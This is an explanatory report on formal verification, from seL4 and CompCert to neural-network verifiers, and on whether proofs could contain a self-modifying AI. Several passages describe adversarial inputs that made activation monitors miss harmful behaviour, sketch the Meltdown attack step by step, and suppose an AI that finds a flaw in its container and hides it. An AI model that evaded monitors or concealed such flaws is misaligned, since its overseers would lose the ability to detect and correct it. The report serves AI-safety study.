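The verification company Proofcraft extended the seL4 proofs in 2026. It completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors and proved the functional correctness of a RISC-V version that lets critical and less critical tasks share a machine. But *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists the start-up code, a simplified cache model and the lack of a multicore proof as limitations. Seventeen years after the first proof, seL4 is verified only when it uses a single core, although almost every phone and server has several.

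### Other verified systems

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that the machine code behaves as the C program specifies, as long as the program avoids operations that C leaves undefined. In 2009, the project consisted of 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three-quarters of them proof, and had taken around three person-years. A German company now sells CompCert, and another has used it for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

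CompCert also contains a small working gate, a proved checker for the output of an unproved program. A processor has only a few registers, the slots that hold the values it is using, and assigning values to them well is difficult. The unproved program makes the assignment, and the checker then makes sure that no two values needed at the same time share a slot. If the program makes a mistake, the compiler stops with an error instead of producing faulty code.

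HACL\*, a library of cryptographic routines, first appeared in 2017. Its developers proved that each routine gives the right answer, stays within its own memory, and doesn't let secret keys affect the order of its instructions or the memory addresses it uses. This last property prevents the most common timing leaks. The simplest routines took about a person-week each, while the hardest took several months. Firefox adopted some of the code in the library's first year. Python's maintainers began replacing their own routines after researchers found a memory flaw in one of them in 2022, and by April 2025 Python included 15,000 lines of verified code from HACL\*.

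Amazon has applied proof to its cloud authorisation engine, which decides about a billion times a second whether a customer's request may go ahead. Over four years, engineers wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and translated it into Java. They found this more effective than proving the old Java engine correct. To make sure their specification matched what customers relied on, they also compared the two engines on about 10¹⁵ real requests before switching in 2024.

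Proofs about larger programs usually establish weaker properties. In 2003, a French research group used an automatic tool called Astrée to prove that 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 would never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside an array. The proof did not cover whether the aircraft would turn in the direction the pilot wanted.

The table compares these systems with IronFleet, a 2015 Microsoft project that verified two programs for groups of computers that have to work together.

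| System | Size | Property proved | Effort | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | The code does only what its specification allows | 20.5 person-years, including tools | Assembly and start-up code, caches, hardware and, until later, the compiler |
| CompCert (2009) | About 6,000 lines of compiler code | Machine code behaves like the C program | About 3 person-years | The stage that reads C, the assembler, Coq |
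| HACL\* (2017) | About 7,000 lines of C | Correct answers, safe memory use, no branches or addresses that depend on secrets | A week to several months per routine | The proof tools, the translator to C, the compiler, the processor |
| IronFleet (2015) | About 5,100 lines | The computers together behave like one correct machine and keep making progress | About 3.7 person-years | The network interface, the compiler, the operating system |
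| A340 flight control (2003) | 132,000 lines of C | No arithmetic or memory errors | About 80 minutes of computing, after two years' work on the tool | The compiler and hardware |

Apart from the A340 software, the programs in the table are all under 10,000 lines long.

### Bugs at the edges of proofs

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers for three years and published the results in 2011. They generated random C programs with a tool called Csmith and compiled each one with several compilers. If the compiled versions produced different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong. The team found more than 325 bugs, including many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

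Csmith found bugs in CompCert too. Some were in the early, not yet verified stage that reads the C program. Another arose because the processor model omitted a 16-bit limit on numbers in instructions, so CompCert produced instructions containing numbers that were too large. But after about six processor-years of testing, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong translations in the verified middle of the compiler, although they found some in that part of every other compiler they tested.

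In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, and found 16. Eleven were in the unproved layer between the verified code and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, which are hard to get right. One proof assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, but the system used a kind of connection that sometimes does. One of the faulty tools could report success for an incorrect program.

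These two studies strongly support using proof for the parts it covers. They also show that calling a whole product "verified" can mislead, since users depend just as much on the parts nobody verified.

A far more widespread failure came from the hardware. In January 2018, researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack on features found in most modern processors. To save time, a processor starts work on later instructions before it knows whether it should run them, and discards the results if it should not. In a Meltdown attack, a program uses this to read a secret byte from the kernel's memory:

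1. The program asks for the forbidden byte, and the processor fetches it before finishing the permission check.
2. The next instruction uses the byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose one of 256 places in the program's own memory, and the processor copies that place into its cache.
3. The permission check fails, and the processor discards the byte but leaves the copy in the cache.
4. The program reads all 256 places and times each one. The fastest is the one in the cache, and its position gives the value of the byte.

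Spectre instead trains the processor to guess wrongly while it runs someone else's code, so that the victim's own instructions leave similar traces. Proofs about software normally use a model in which discarded work leaves no trace. The proofs correctly showed that no secret leaks in that model, but real processors could leak in a way the model left out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences against both attacks on Intel processors, as ordinary kernels also had to. Sison (2026) describes work to extend seL4's proofs to timing leaks, but these proofs will hold only on processors with features that can close those leaks.

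For years, nearly everyone who reasoned about secure software used a model of the machine that left out something important, even though the designers of these processors had not tried to deceive anyone. Builders who hope to use proofs to contain an AI should expect similar gaps in their own models.

### How larger software manages without full proof

Linux has about 40 million lines of source code, more than 5,000 times as many as the first seL4 proof covered. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that mainstream operating systems contain thousands of faults, even if quality has improved since the rule first appeared. Linux also has about ten critical exploits a year.

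AI has recently made it more obvious how many flaws software contains. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed over 90 per cent. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge a bank's website certificate. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that Google has patched 62 Chrome vulnerabilities that an unreleased Anthropic model found. Thirteen of them let code escape from the sandbox, the closed area where Chrome runs web pages.

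Developers of large software use several imperfect methods together. Maintainers review proposed changes to Linux, and automatic tools send the kernel millions of strange requests to see whether it crashes. Chrome puts each website in a sandbox so that a single bug rarely gives an attacker control of the whole computer.

Type systems provide something closer to proof. The Rust compiler rejects any program that might use memory after freeing it, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. It therefore enforces this one property without anyone writing a proof by hand. Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust and similar languages, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involve memory errors fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025.

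Linux also has a gate much like Necula and Lee's. Users can add small programs to the running kernel, but each program must first pass a checker meant to reject any that might not finish or might use memory outside its permitted range. The checker analyzes the program's code directly instead of requiring a proof to come with it. Nobody has fully verified the checker, and attackers have several times found unsafe programs that it accepted.

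Tools for proving more about Linux have trouble with its size. Kothari, Awadhutkar and Tamrawi tried a leading tool on the kernel in *Insights for Practicing Engineers from a Formal Verification Study* (2016), and concluded that serious obstacles to using such tools would remain even if the problem of scale were solved.

### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before their aircraft can carry people. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, sets five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and people who didn't do the work must check much of it.

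They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. A decision with ten conditions usually needs at least 11 tests, compared with the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

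Klein and colleagues point out that even this level of testing can miss some faults. If a kernel writes a wrong number into the tables that control access to memory, a test may run every line and every decision without revealing the mistake. A supplement to DO-178C accordingly lets developers use formal proof in place of some tests.

Certification relies mostly on evidence about how people wrote and checked the software because, as Butler and Finelli explained, nobody can test it for a billion hours. It also depends on the requirements being right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a new control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software largely did what Boeing had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

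### Why the cost rises so steeply

Proving a statement takes much more work when the statement depends on many definitions. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) from seL4 and two other large projects. They found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting the definitions it depends on. A statement twice as large tended to need a proof about four times as long. By this measure, the size of the short statement "No agent can open a network connection" includes the definitions of an agent, a connection and everything that can open one.

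Heiser explains how dividing a system into modules reduces the effort of verifying it. If the effort equals the square of the specification's size, a specification of 100 units takes 10,000 units of effort, while ten modules of 10 units each take 100 apiece, or 1,000 in total. He calls this calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original one. Modularity also didn't help much with seL4, whose parts depend closely on one another.

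A crude estimate for Linux assumes that its specification would be about 5,300 times as large as seL4's, in proportion to its code. If Linux could be divided into 5,300 independent parts, each as difficult to verify as seL4, the proofs would take about 59,000 person-years, or 6,000 people working for ten years. If it had to be verified as a single block, they would take more than 300 million person-years. Both figures are unreliable, particularly as AI begins to reduce the human work of writing proofs, but the gap between them suggests that a system's structure matters more than its length.

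Heiser (2009) announced the first proof to other developers in *seL4 kernel is formally verified*. He wrote that verification was out of the question for any kernel other than a microkernel, but that people could still verify larger systems piece by piece on top of a verified kernel. His group has since used this approach to build LionsOS, an operating system made of small separate programs. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same device. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify parts of this size.

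### Which conditions an AI could meet

The developers of seL4, CompCert, HACL\* and Amazon's engine wrote them with proof in mind. An AI's builders could do the same with the ordinary software around it, including the gate, the records and the code that grants permissions. An AI that writes its own tools could write them in a language like Dafny. But this approach doesn't extend to a trained network's weights, because nobody writes them.

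Verified programs also have specifications that people can finish writing, though some are long. The first abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. Writing it was feasible because a kernel manages memory, messages and permissions, which are all inside the computer. The seL4 team has already proved some security properties that an AI's builders would want, such as keeping an agent from writing to another program's memory, but the builders would have no similar work to start from when specifying a rule like "never help anyone make a weapon".

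The verified part of a self-modifying system would have to change slowly, which is a serious constraint. Linux developers merge about 13,000 changes every nine or ten weeks, while one new seL4 feature that took a day to write took about a week to verify. The rest of the system could change faster, since the seL4 proofs apply whatever programs run on top of seL4.

A military research programme tested this arrangement on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter ran its flight software and a Linux virtual machine on top of seL4. Professional attackers received full control of the Linux part, as if they had already broken in, but could not get out or disrupt the rest of the system. Klein and colleagues accept that this does not prove security, but the attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the test vehicles. The kernel would treat a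 self-modifying AI in that virtual machine like any other untrusted program.

But a large AI would not fit in that virtual machine. It runs on thousands of graphics chips, which read and write memory directly, and the seL4 proofs hold only if such devices are absent or behave correctly. Extra hardware can limit which memory a device reaches, but then the guarantee also depends on that hardware. A more realistic design would leave the AI's own computers unverified and pass every message between them and the outside world through a small machine running seL4. That machine could enforce rules about where messages go, but could check very little of what they mean.

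The AI might also search for mistakes in the proof's assumptions more persistently than anyone attacking a helicopter would. The cache flaw was in every version of seL4 until July 2026, in a place that the developers had openly listed as unproved. Anthropic reported the faults from outside, and the developers could fix them before anyone exploited them. An AI that found such a fault in its own container might not report it.

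## Whether trained neural networks can be specified and verified like programs

The seL4 developers knew what each part of their kernel was for, so they knew what to prove about it. Nobody assigns a purpose to the individual weights of a neural network, because training adjusts them all together to reduce an error score. Someone trying to verify a trained network therefore has a full description of its arithmetic, which is mostly multiplication and addition, but no account of what each part is for.

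Researchers can sometimes work out what a trained network's weights do. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It converted the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities, a method few programmers would think of. A short proof that the network adds correctly would have to follow this method, so nobody could write one before researchers had discovered how the network worked.

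### Carrying a range through a network

Even without such an explanation, a program called a verifier can prove some things about a network. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

A verifier can prove that a toy network's output never exceeds 110 when the input *x* is any number from 100 to 101. The network has two neurons, *a* = ReLU(2*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*x*), and its output is *y* = *a* − *b*. The verifier first bounds the neurons, finding that *a* lies between 200 and 202 and *b* lies between 100 and 101. It then uses those bounds to show that the output is at least 200 − 101 = 99 and at most 202 − 100 = 102. These two steps cover infinitely many inputs.

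The output also never exceeds 101.5, since *y* is simply *x* for positive numbers, but the verifier has not proved this. It combined the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, although *a* is largest when *x* is 101 and *b* is smallest when *x* is 100. Splitting the input range helps. For *x* from 100 to 100.5 the same steps give an output of at most 101, and for *x* from 100.5 to 101 they give at most 101.5. Each input range split in this way doubles the work, which is practical for a single input but not for the roughly 150,000 input numbers in a small colour photograph.

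The error also grows as a network gets deeper. Suppose the output goes into a second copy of the same two neurons, then a third, and so on:

| Copies in a row | True output | Guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 101 | 99 to 102 |
| 2 | 100 to 101 | 96 to 105 |
| 3 | 100 to 101 | 87 to 114 |
| 4 | 100 to 101 | 60 to 141 |
| 5 | 100 to 101 | −21 to 222 |

Every guarantee in the table is correct, but the last one is nearly useless. The method is sound and incomplete, like the bank's gate.

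Better verifiers keep formulas instead of ranges. If the verifier stores *a* = 2*x* and *b* = *x*, the subtraction gives exactly *x*, however many copies there are. Error returns when a neuron's total, *z*, could be negative or positive. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*z*) bends at 0, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. The upper line is (*z* + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0. To remove this error, the verifier can treat negative and positive *z* as separate cases, but each neuron it splits this way may double the number of cases.

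The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and whose outputs can be tightly bounded by tracking only the range of each value. But building the second network would probably take an exponential amount of work.

### Why exact answers can be so expensive

A verifier can always find out whether a ReLU network meets a requirement by checking every on-off pattern of its neurons, so Rice's theorem does not rule out verification. Once a pattern is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks the requirement. However, a network with *n* ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

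In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks against requirements made of linear inequalities is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every ReLU network could therefore also be used to solve thousands of famously hard puzzles quickly, and most experts think that no such method exists. One of these puzzles asks whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies a long list of conditions such as "A or not-B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(*B* − *A* − *C*) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such neuron for each condition, with extra neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, can output 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Verifying that the output never reaches 0 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

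*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that this result is why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. But the theorem describes the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its designers had compressed a huge table of advice into 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. One requirement was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities, and splits a neuron into its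 on and off cases only when it has to. It proved some of the requirements and found inputs that violated others. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

Verifiers have become much better since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

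Most of the competition's other tests concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Here are the best results for a few of the networks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice suits the positions of the aircraft | 139 hold, 47 fail |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | Label survives small changes to one or more pixels | All 18 hold |
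| Road-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes | 36 of 45 fail, none proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | Winning program proved 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label | 418 hold, 662 fail |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winning program proved every requirement for it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the VGG-16 checks changed only one pixel, and the designers of the transformer test had removed the images that a simple method could already verify. Difficulty can also vary between networks that do exactly the same thing. One set of tests contains networks deliberately rewritten to behave identically but with more neurons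 near their on-off point, which makes them harder to verify. A gate could therefore accept one version of a network and run out of time on an equivalent one.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. One network trained for verification got 83.5 per cent right, and a verifier could guarantee that 66 per cent of the set would still be classified correctly after any tiny change to the image. For changes four times as large, a network of the same design got 57 per cent right, with 35 per cent guaranteed.

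### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges marked as wrong or unsupported. The judges can check a claim that a requirement fails by running the network on the input that supposedly violates it, but they have no such test for a claim that a requirement holds. One verifier, ACT, reported that all 200 requirements for the vision transformers held. That may be correct, but it is unconfirmed, because the strongest verifier could prove only 123 of them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require that every claim that a requirement holds come with a proof that a small program can check.

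A correct proof may also describe slightly different arithmetic from what the computer performs. Most verifiers model exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so even the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that ignoring rounding makes a proof completely irrelevant to the real model. That is too strong when the requirement holds by a wide margin, but the concern is fair in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one exact version of the software for judging failures, because an input might break a requirement on one version and satisfy it on another.

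### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply uncertain numbers together. An attention head (one of the units that move information between words) computes a "query" from one word and a "key" from another, then multiplies them to calculate how strongly the first word should attend to the second. Both the query and the key are uncertain, whereas in the toy network above the verifier only multiplied uncertain numbers by fixed weights.

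*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) introduces a way to tighten the bounds used to verify transformers. If *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product can't be larger than either of them, so either can serve as an upper limit. An earlier method always used *q*. When *q* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.1, this gives a limit of 0.9, although the product is only 0.09 and *k* would have given a limit of 0.1. The new method uses the smaller of the two, which equals *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*) and can therefore be bounded with existing techniques for ReLU. This gave tighter bounds on most of 1,400 tasks. But the ten models tested only classified text as positive or negative, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

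Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that finding the worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard even if the head reads only two words or parts of words, but easy if the query is fixed. Ataei also developed a bound that was tighter than those from standard methods on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The tests treated each head separately, but in the working model the heads feed into one another through 12 layers, and errors can grow as they did in the table of ranges.

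*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The aim is to prove that the model's choice of next word or word-part stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Analysing how all 50,257 options respond to the change would take too much computation, so the method examines a smaller set in detail.

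Current frontier models are far larger. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a model with a few billion parameters was far beyond what verification tools could usefully handle, and these results are consistent with his claim.

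There is a gap in input coverage as well as in the number of parameters. A robustness proof covers only inputs very close to one chosen example. GPT-2 can read up to 1,024 words or parts of words at a time, so the number of possible inputs has more than 4,800 digits, and nearly all of those inputs are far from any example.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof about all of a network's inputs needs to be much shorter than a list of those inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened their proofs by first working out what a network does. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithm in a network's weights.

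Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Only 16.8 million inputs are possible, so a computer can find a model's exact accuracy by trying them all, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the largest number is 40 and the next is 38, 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as 38. The numbers' positions hardly matter. The researchers could therefore check a much smaller set of representative inputs and prove that the models do at least as well on the rest. The proof took about 34 million operations and showed that the models were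 right at least 95.3 per cent of the time on average.

Still shorter proofs used more of the explanation. One took about two million operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70 per cent. The guarantee fell because the explanation covered the parts of the weights that compare and copy numbers, but not the small irregularities that look like noise. These do little harm when the model runs, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the cruder ones guaranteed an accuracy of less than a thousandth of one per cent. They consider the build-up of unexplained errors the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

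Later work has remained small in scale. Wilson Wu and others (2024) studied networks that combine two ways of shuffling five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy, but only for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a test of explanations, since a vague or mistaken explanation will produce a weak guarantee or a long proof. That seems the better use for now, because researchers can show how much of a network's behaviour their explanation accounts for even if the task, such as finding the largest of four numbers, is too simple to need a guarantee.

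### What nobody can write down

All these proofs have an exact requirement to meet. For example, an image classifier is robust around an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from the same pixel of *x* by at most ε. This definition is useful because it avoids the question people care about most, which is whether the label is correct. Nobody has a mathematical definition of how stop signs look, so meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee that a picture labelled "stop sign" shows one.

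There is no agreed formula for "does not deceive" either. People often define lying as saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead. Applying that to a network would require defining which outputs count as assertions, which patterns of numbers count as beliefs, and what counts as intent. A definition of deception would also have to allow fiction and honest mistakes but forbid true statements chosen to mislead. "Harmless" is even harder to define because it also depends on what people do with an answer, which raises the problem of world models again.

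A developer could avoid defining honesty by training a second network to score the model's outputs for dishonesty, and then try to prove that the score never exceeds 0.1. This requirement is exact, but a model could meet it and still write dishonest outputs that the second network fails to detect.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how much of even a modest aim can be lost when it is turned into a property to verify. The motivation was laws that require a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when asked, and the danger of bad medical advice from chatbots. For disclosure, the researchers took questions such as "Are you a robot?", generated variations of each, and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions of each question and asked whether a small network gives every point in the box the same label. The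 winning program settled all 1,080 checks, including the medical ones.

Scale was not a problem here, but the proof leaves out most of what the law requires. A new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply or the language model that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier. Some failures may not matter, because many points in a box correspond to no sentence.

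Larger and faster verifiers would not solve this problem. They may also be least needed where the requirement is easiest to write. For example, if a company can list the strings that its chatbot must never print, a simple filter can check every reply for them. Developers need to examine the network itself to find things that no simple filter can recognise in the text, such as a concealed goal or a deliberate lie.

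### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid verifying networks by extracting ordinary programs from them. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others tried this in 2024 with a system called MIPS. It trains a small network on a task, simplifies the network into a machine with a limited number of states, and looks for a short formula for how the machine moves between them. MIPS produced working Python code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the code directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

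If developers replace the network with the extracted program, they only need to verify the program and decide whether it works well enough. If they keep the network and use the program to explain it, they must also prove that the two always agree, which is another network-verification problem.

Nobody has extracted a readable program with anything like the abilities of a modern language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using the known links between types of transformer and simpler mathematical machines, which could reveal what a given design can and cannot compute. That may help to rule out some behaviour, but it doesn't turn a particular model's weights into code. A large part of those weights probably stores facts and habits of language that have no short description, so an extracted program might contain enormous tables. It might then be little easier to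 understand than the original network, and it would still need a specification.

### Requirements about a network's insides

Another approach is to look for a measurable sign of dishonesty inside the network. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal numbers, known as a probe, whose reading tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones. They could then require that the model never assert a statement whose reading is below some threshold. This requirement is stated in terms of numbers that a verifier can try to bound, rather than beliefs or intentions.

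Some of the tools for this exist. Ataei's method can bound how far one attention head shifts a probe's reading over a whole range of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to prove that a finding about where a model directs its attention on one input holds for all nearby inputs. But neither method can prove that a reading means what researchers think it means. Evidence for that comes from examples, and a misleading probe would undermine the proof as the stuck gauge did at the waterworks.

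A probe can also fail when somebody tries to fool it. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that detect signs of harmful activity in a language model's internal numbers. They searched for inputs that would make the model misbehave while those numbers looked normal. The monitors had caught every ordinary attack, but against these inputs their detection rate often fell to zero, while the attacks still worked about 90 per cent of the time. The harmful behaviour did not depend on the pattern that the monitors were trained to detect.

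## Whether safety properties last when a system modifies itself

A proof about a neural network covers only one set of weights, and the next round of training changes them. Ordinary programs can also rewrite themselves, and researchers have proved that some of them keep certain properties through every rewrite.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Self-modifying programs are common. An operating system loads new code as it starts, and a web browser translates the scripts on a page into machine code while the page is open. For decades, standard proof methods could not handle such programs because they required the code in memory to stay the same. In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed that requirement by treating instructions as data, like the numbers a program works on.

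In their system, a proof about a routine begins with a condition on the contents of memory, which can include the routine's own instructions, and ends with a condition on the contents of memory afterwards. If the routine changes the instruction at address 500, the second condition includes the new instruction, and the proof about the code that runs next starts from that condition. Code at addresses that the routine doesn't change needs no new proof. They certified a series of example programs that run on ordinary processors. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later automated part of this work with an analyser, itself proved correct, that extracts memory-safety properties from several of the same examples.

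*Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) presents a verified compiler that keeps producing new code as a program runs. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code and runs the result straight away. Myreen's compiler accepts a language with eight instructions. In one version, it first translates each jump into a call back to itself. If the program reaches that call, the compiler translates the code at the destination and overwrites the call with a direct jump. The compiler therefore alters the code that called it, and the resulting machine code depends on which branches the program took.

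Myreen did not need to examine every possible result. He proved that three conditions always hold between calls to the compiler:

- every translated jump is either a call to the compiler that names the right destination or a direct jump to a correct translation of it;
- every other translated instruction does what the original instruction did;
- the compiler itself is intact in memory.

Overwriting a call replaces one permitted form of jump with the other, so the invariant still holds. A processor may keep running an old copy of an instruction after the program has changed it, and Intel's manual was ambiguous about how to prevent this. Myreen's proof relies on the unproved assumption that one particular kind of jump clears the old copies.

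JIT compilers also translate the small programs that users can add to the Linux kernel. In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) verified a new compiler of this kind for 32-bit RISC-V processors and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five others already in use. Linux adopted the new compiler and the bug fixes.

These results show that proof is possible for some self-modifying programs. But a JIT compiler is an easy case, because it is supposed to change how a program runs but not what the program does. The original program is therefore a complete specification for every rewrite. An AI that rewrites itself to become more capable has no such specification, since its owners want the new version to do things the old one couldn't.

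### Keeping a proof up to date

When developers change a verified program in a way its proof doesn't already allow for, they have to repair the proof. The seL4 team found that small local optimisations took little effort to re-verify, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. The effort for larger changes varied enormously. Adding interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several person-months to design and write, and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

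In the most instructive change, which involved less than 5 per cent of the code, the team added "reply capabilities", tokens that let a program answer a message once and then disappear. The kernel already had strict rules for creating and deleting such tokens, and the new ones appeared and disappeared in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that the whole kernel relied on. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites the change as an example of how much work proof maintenance can take, since re-verification took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort.

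*QED at Large* (2020) recounts a 2013 review which concluded that verification had created a "powerful disincentive" to changing the seL4 kernel. By 2023 the kernel's proofs ran to well over a million lines, according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), which developed its extension separately to disturb the existing proofs as little as possible. The seL4 team has nevertheless kept the proofs up to date since 2009. A developer on the seL4 mailing list called predicting how much work a new proof would take "a bit of a black art".

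Some of the work of updating a proof is almost clerical. A proof assistant may choose names for the assumptions in a proof, and a small change to the theorem can alter those names and break any step that mentions them. Researchers have built tools to repair proofs automatically, but *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2020) said that work on fitting these tools into engineers' routines was still in its infancy.

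AI agents have since taken over much of the proof writing in at least one project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. xv6 was not designed for verification, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which the seL4 proofs still don't cover. The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with about 19 for seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to plan the proof and help design its intermediate specifications, and they have not proved that one program cannot leak data to another.

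The proof assistant Rocq checks those 1.6 million lines mechanically, so nobody has to read them. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel. Verifying all of xv6 took two researchers and their agents less than four months, while re-verifying seL4 after a single new feature took about a person-year, though the two projects are too different to compare directly.

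### What has to stay fixed

The xv6 proof also covers programs that nobody has verified. A user can run any program in a sandbox, and the theorem guarantees that it cannot corrupt the kernel or alter any file except those already open to it. The program can still print anything on the screen until the next restart. A sandboxed program could rewrite itself repeatedly without affecting this guarantee, as it could on seL4.

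A property can survive unlimited self-modification if every permitted change preserves it and no change can alter the mechanism that enforces the permissions. Myreen's compiler and the xv6 kernel both enforce a rule on code that can change. When developers change the enforcing mechanism itself, as with seL4's reply capabilities, they need a new proof, and the effort required depends on how many invariants the change disturbs.

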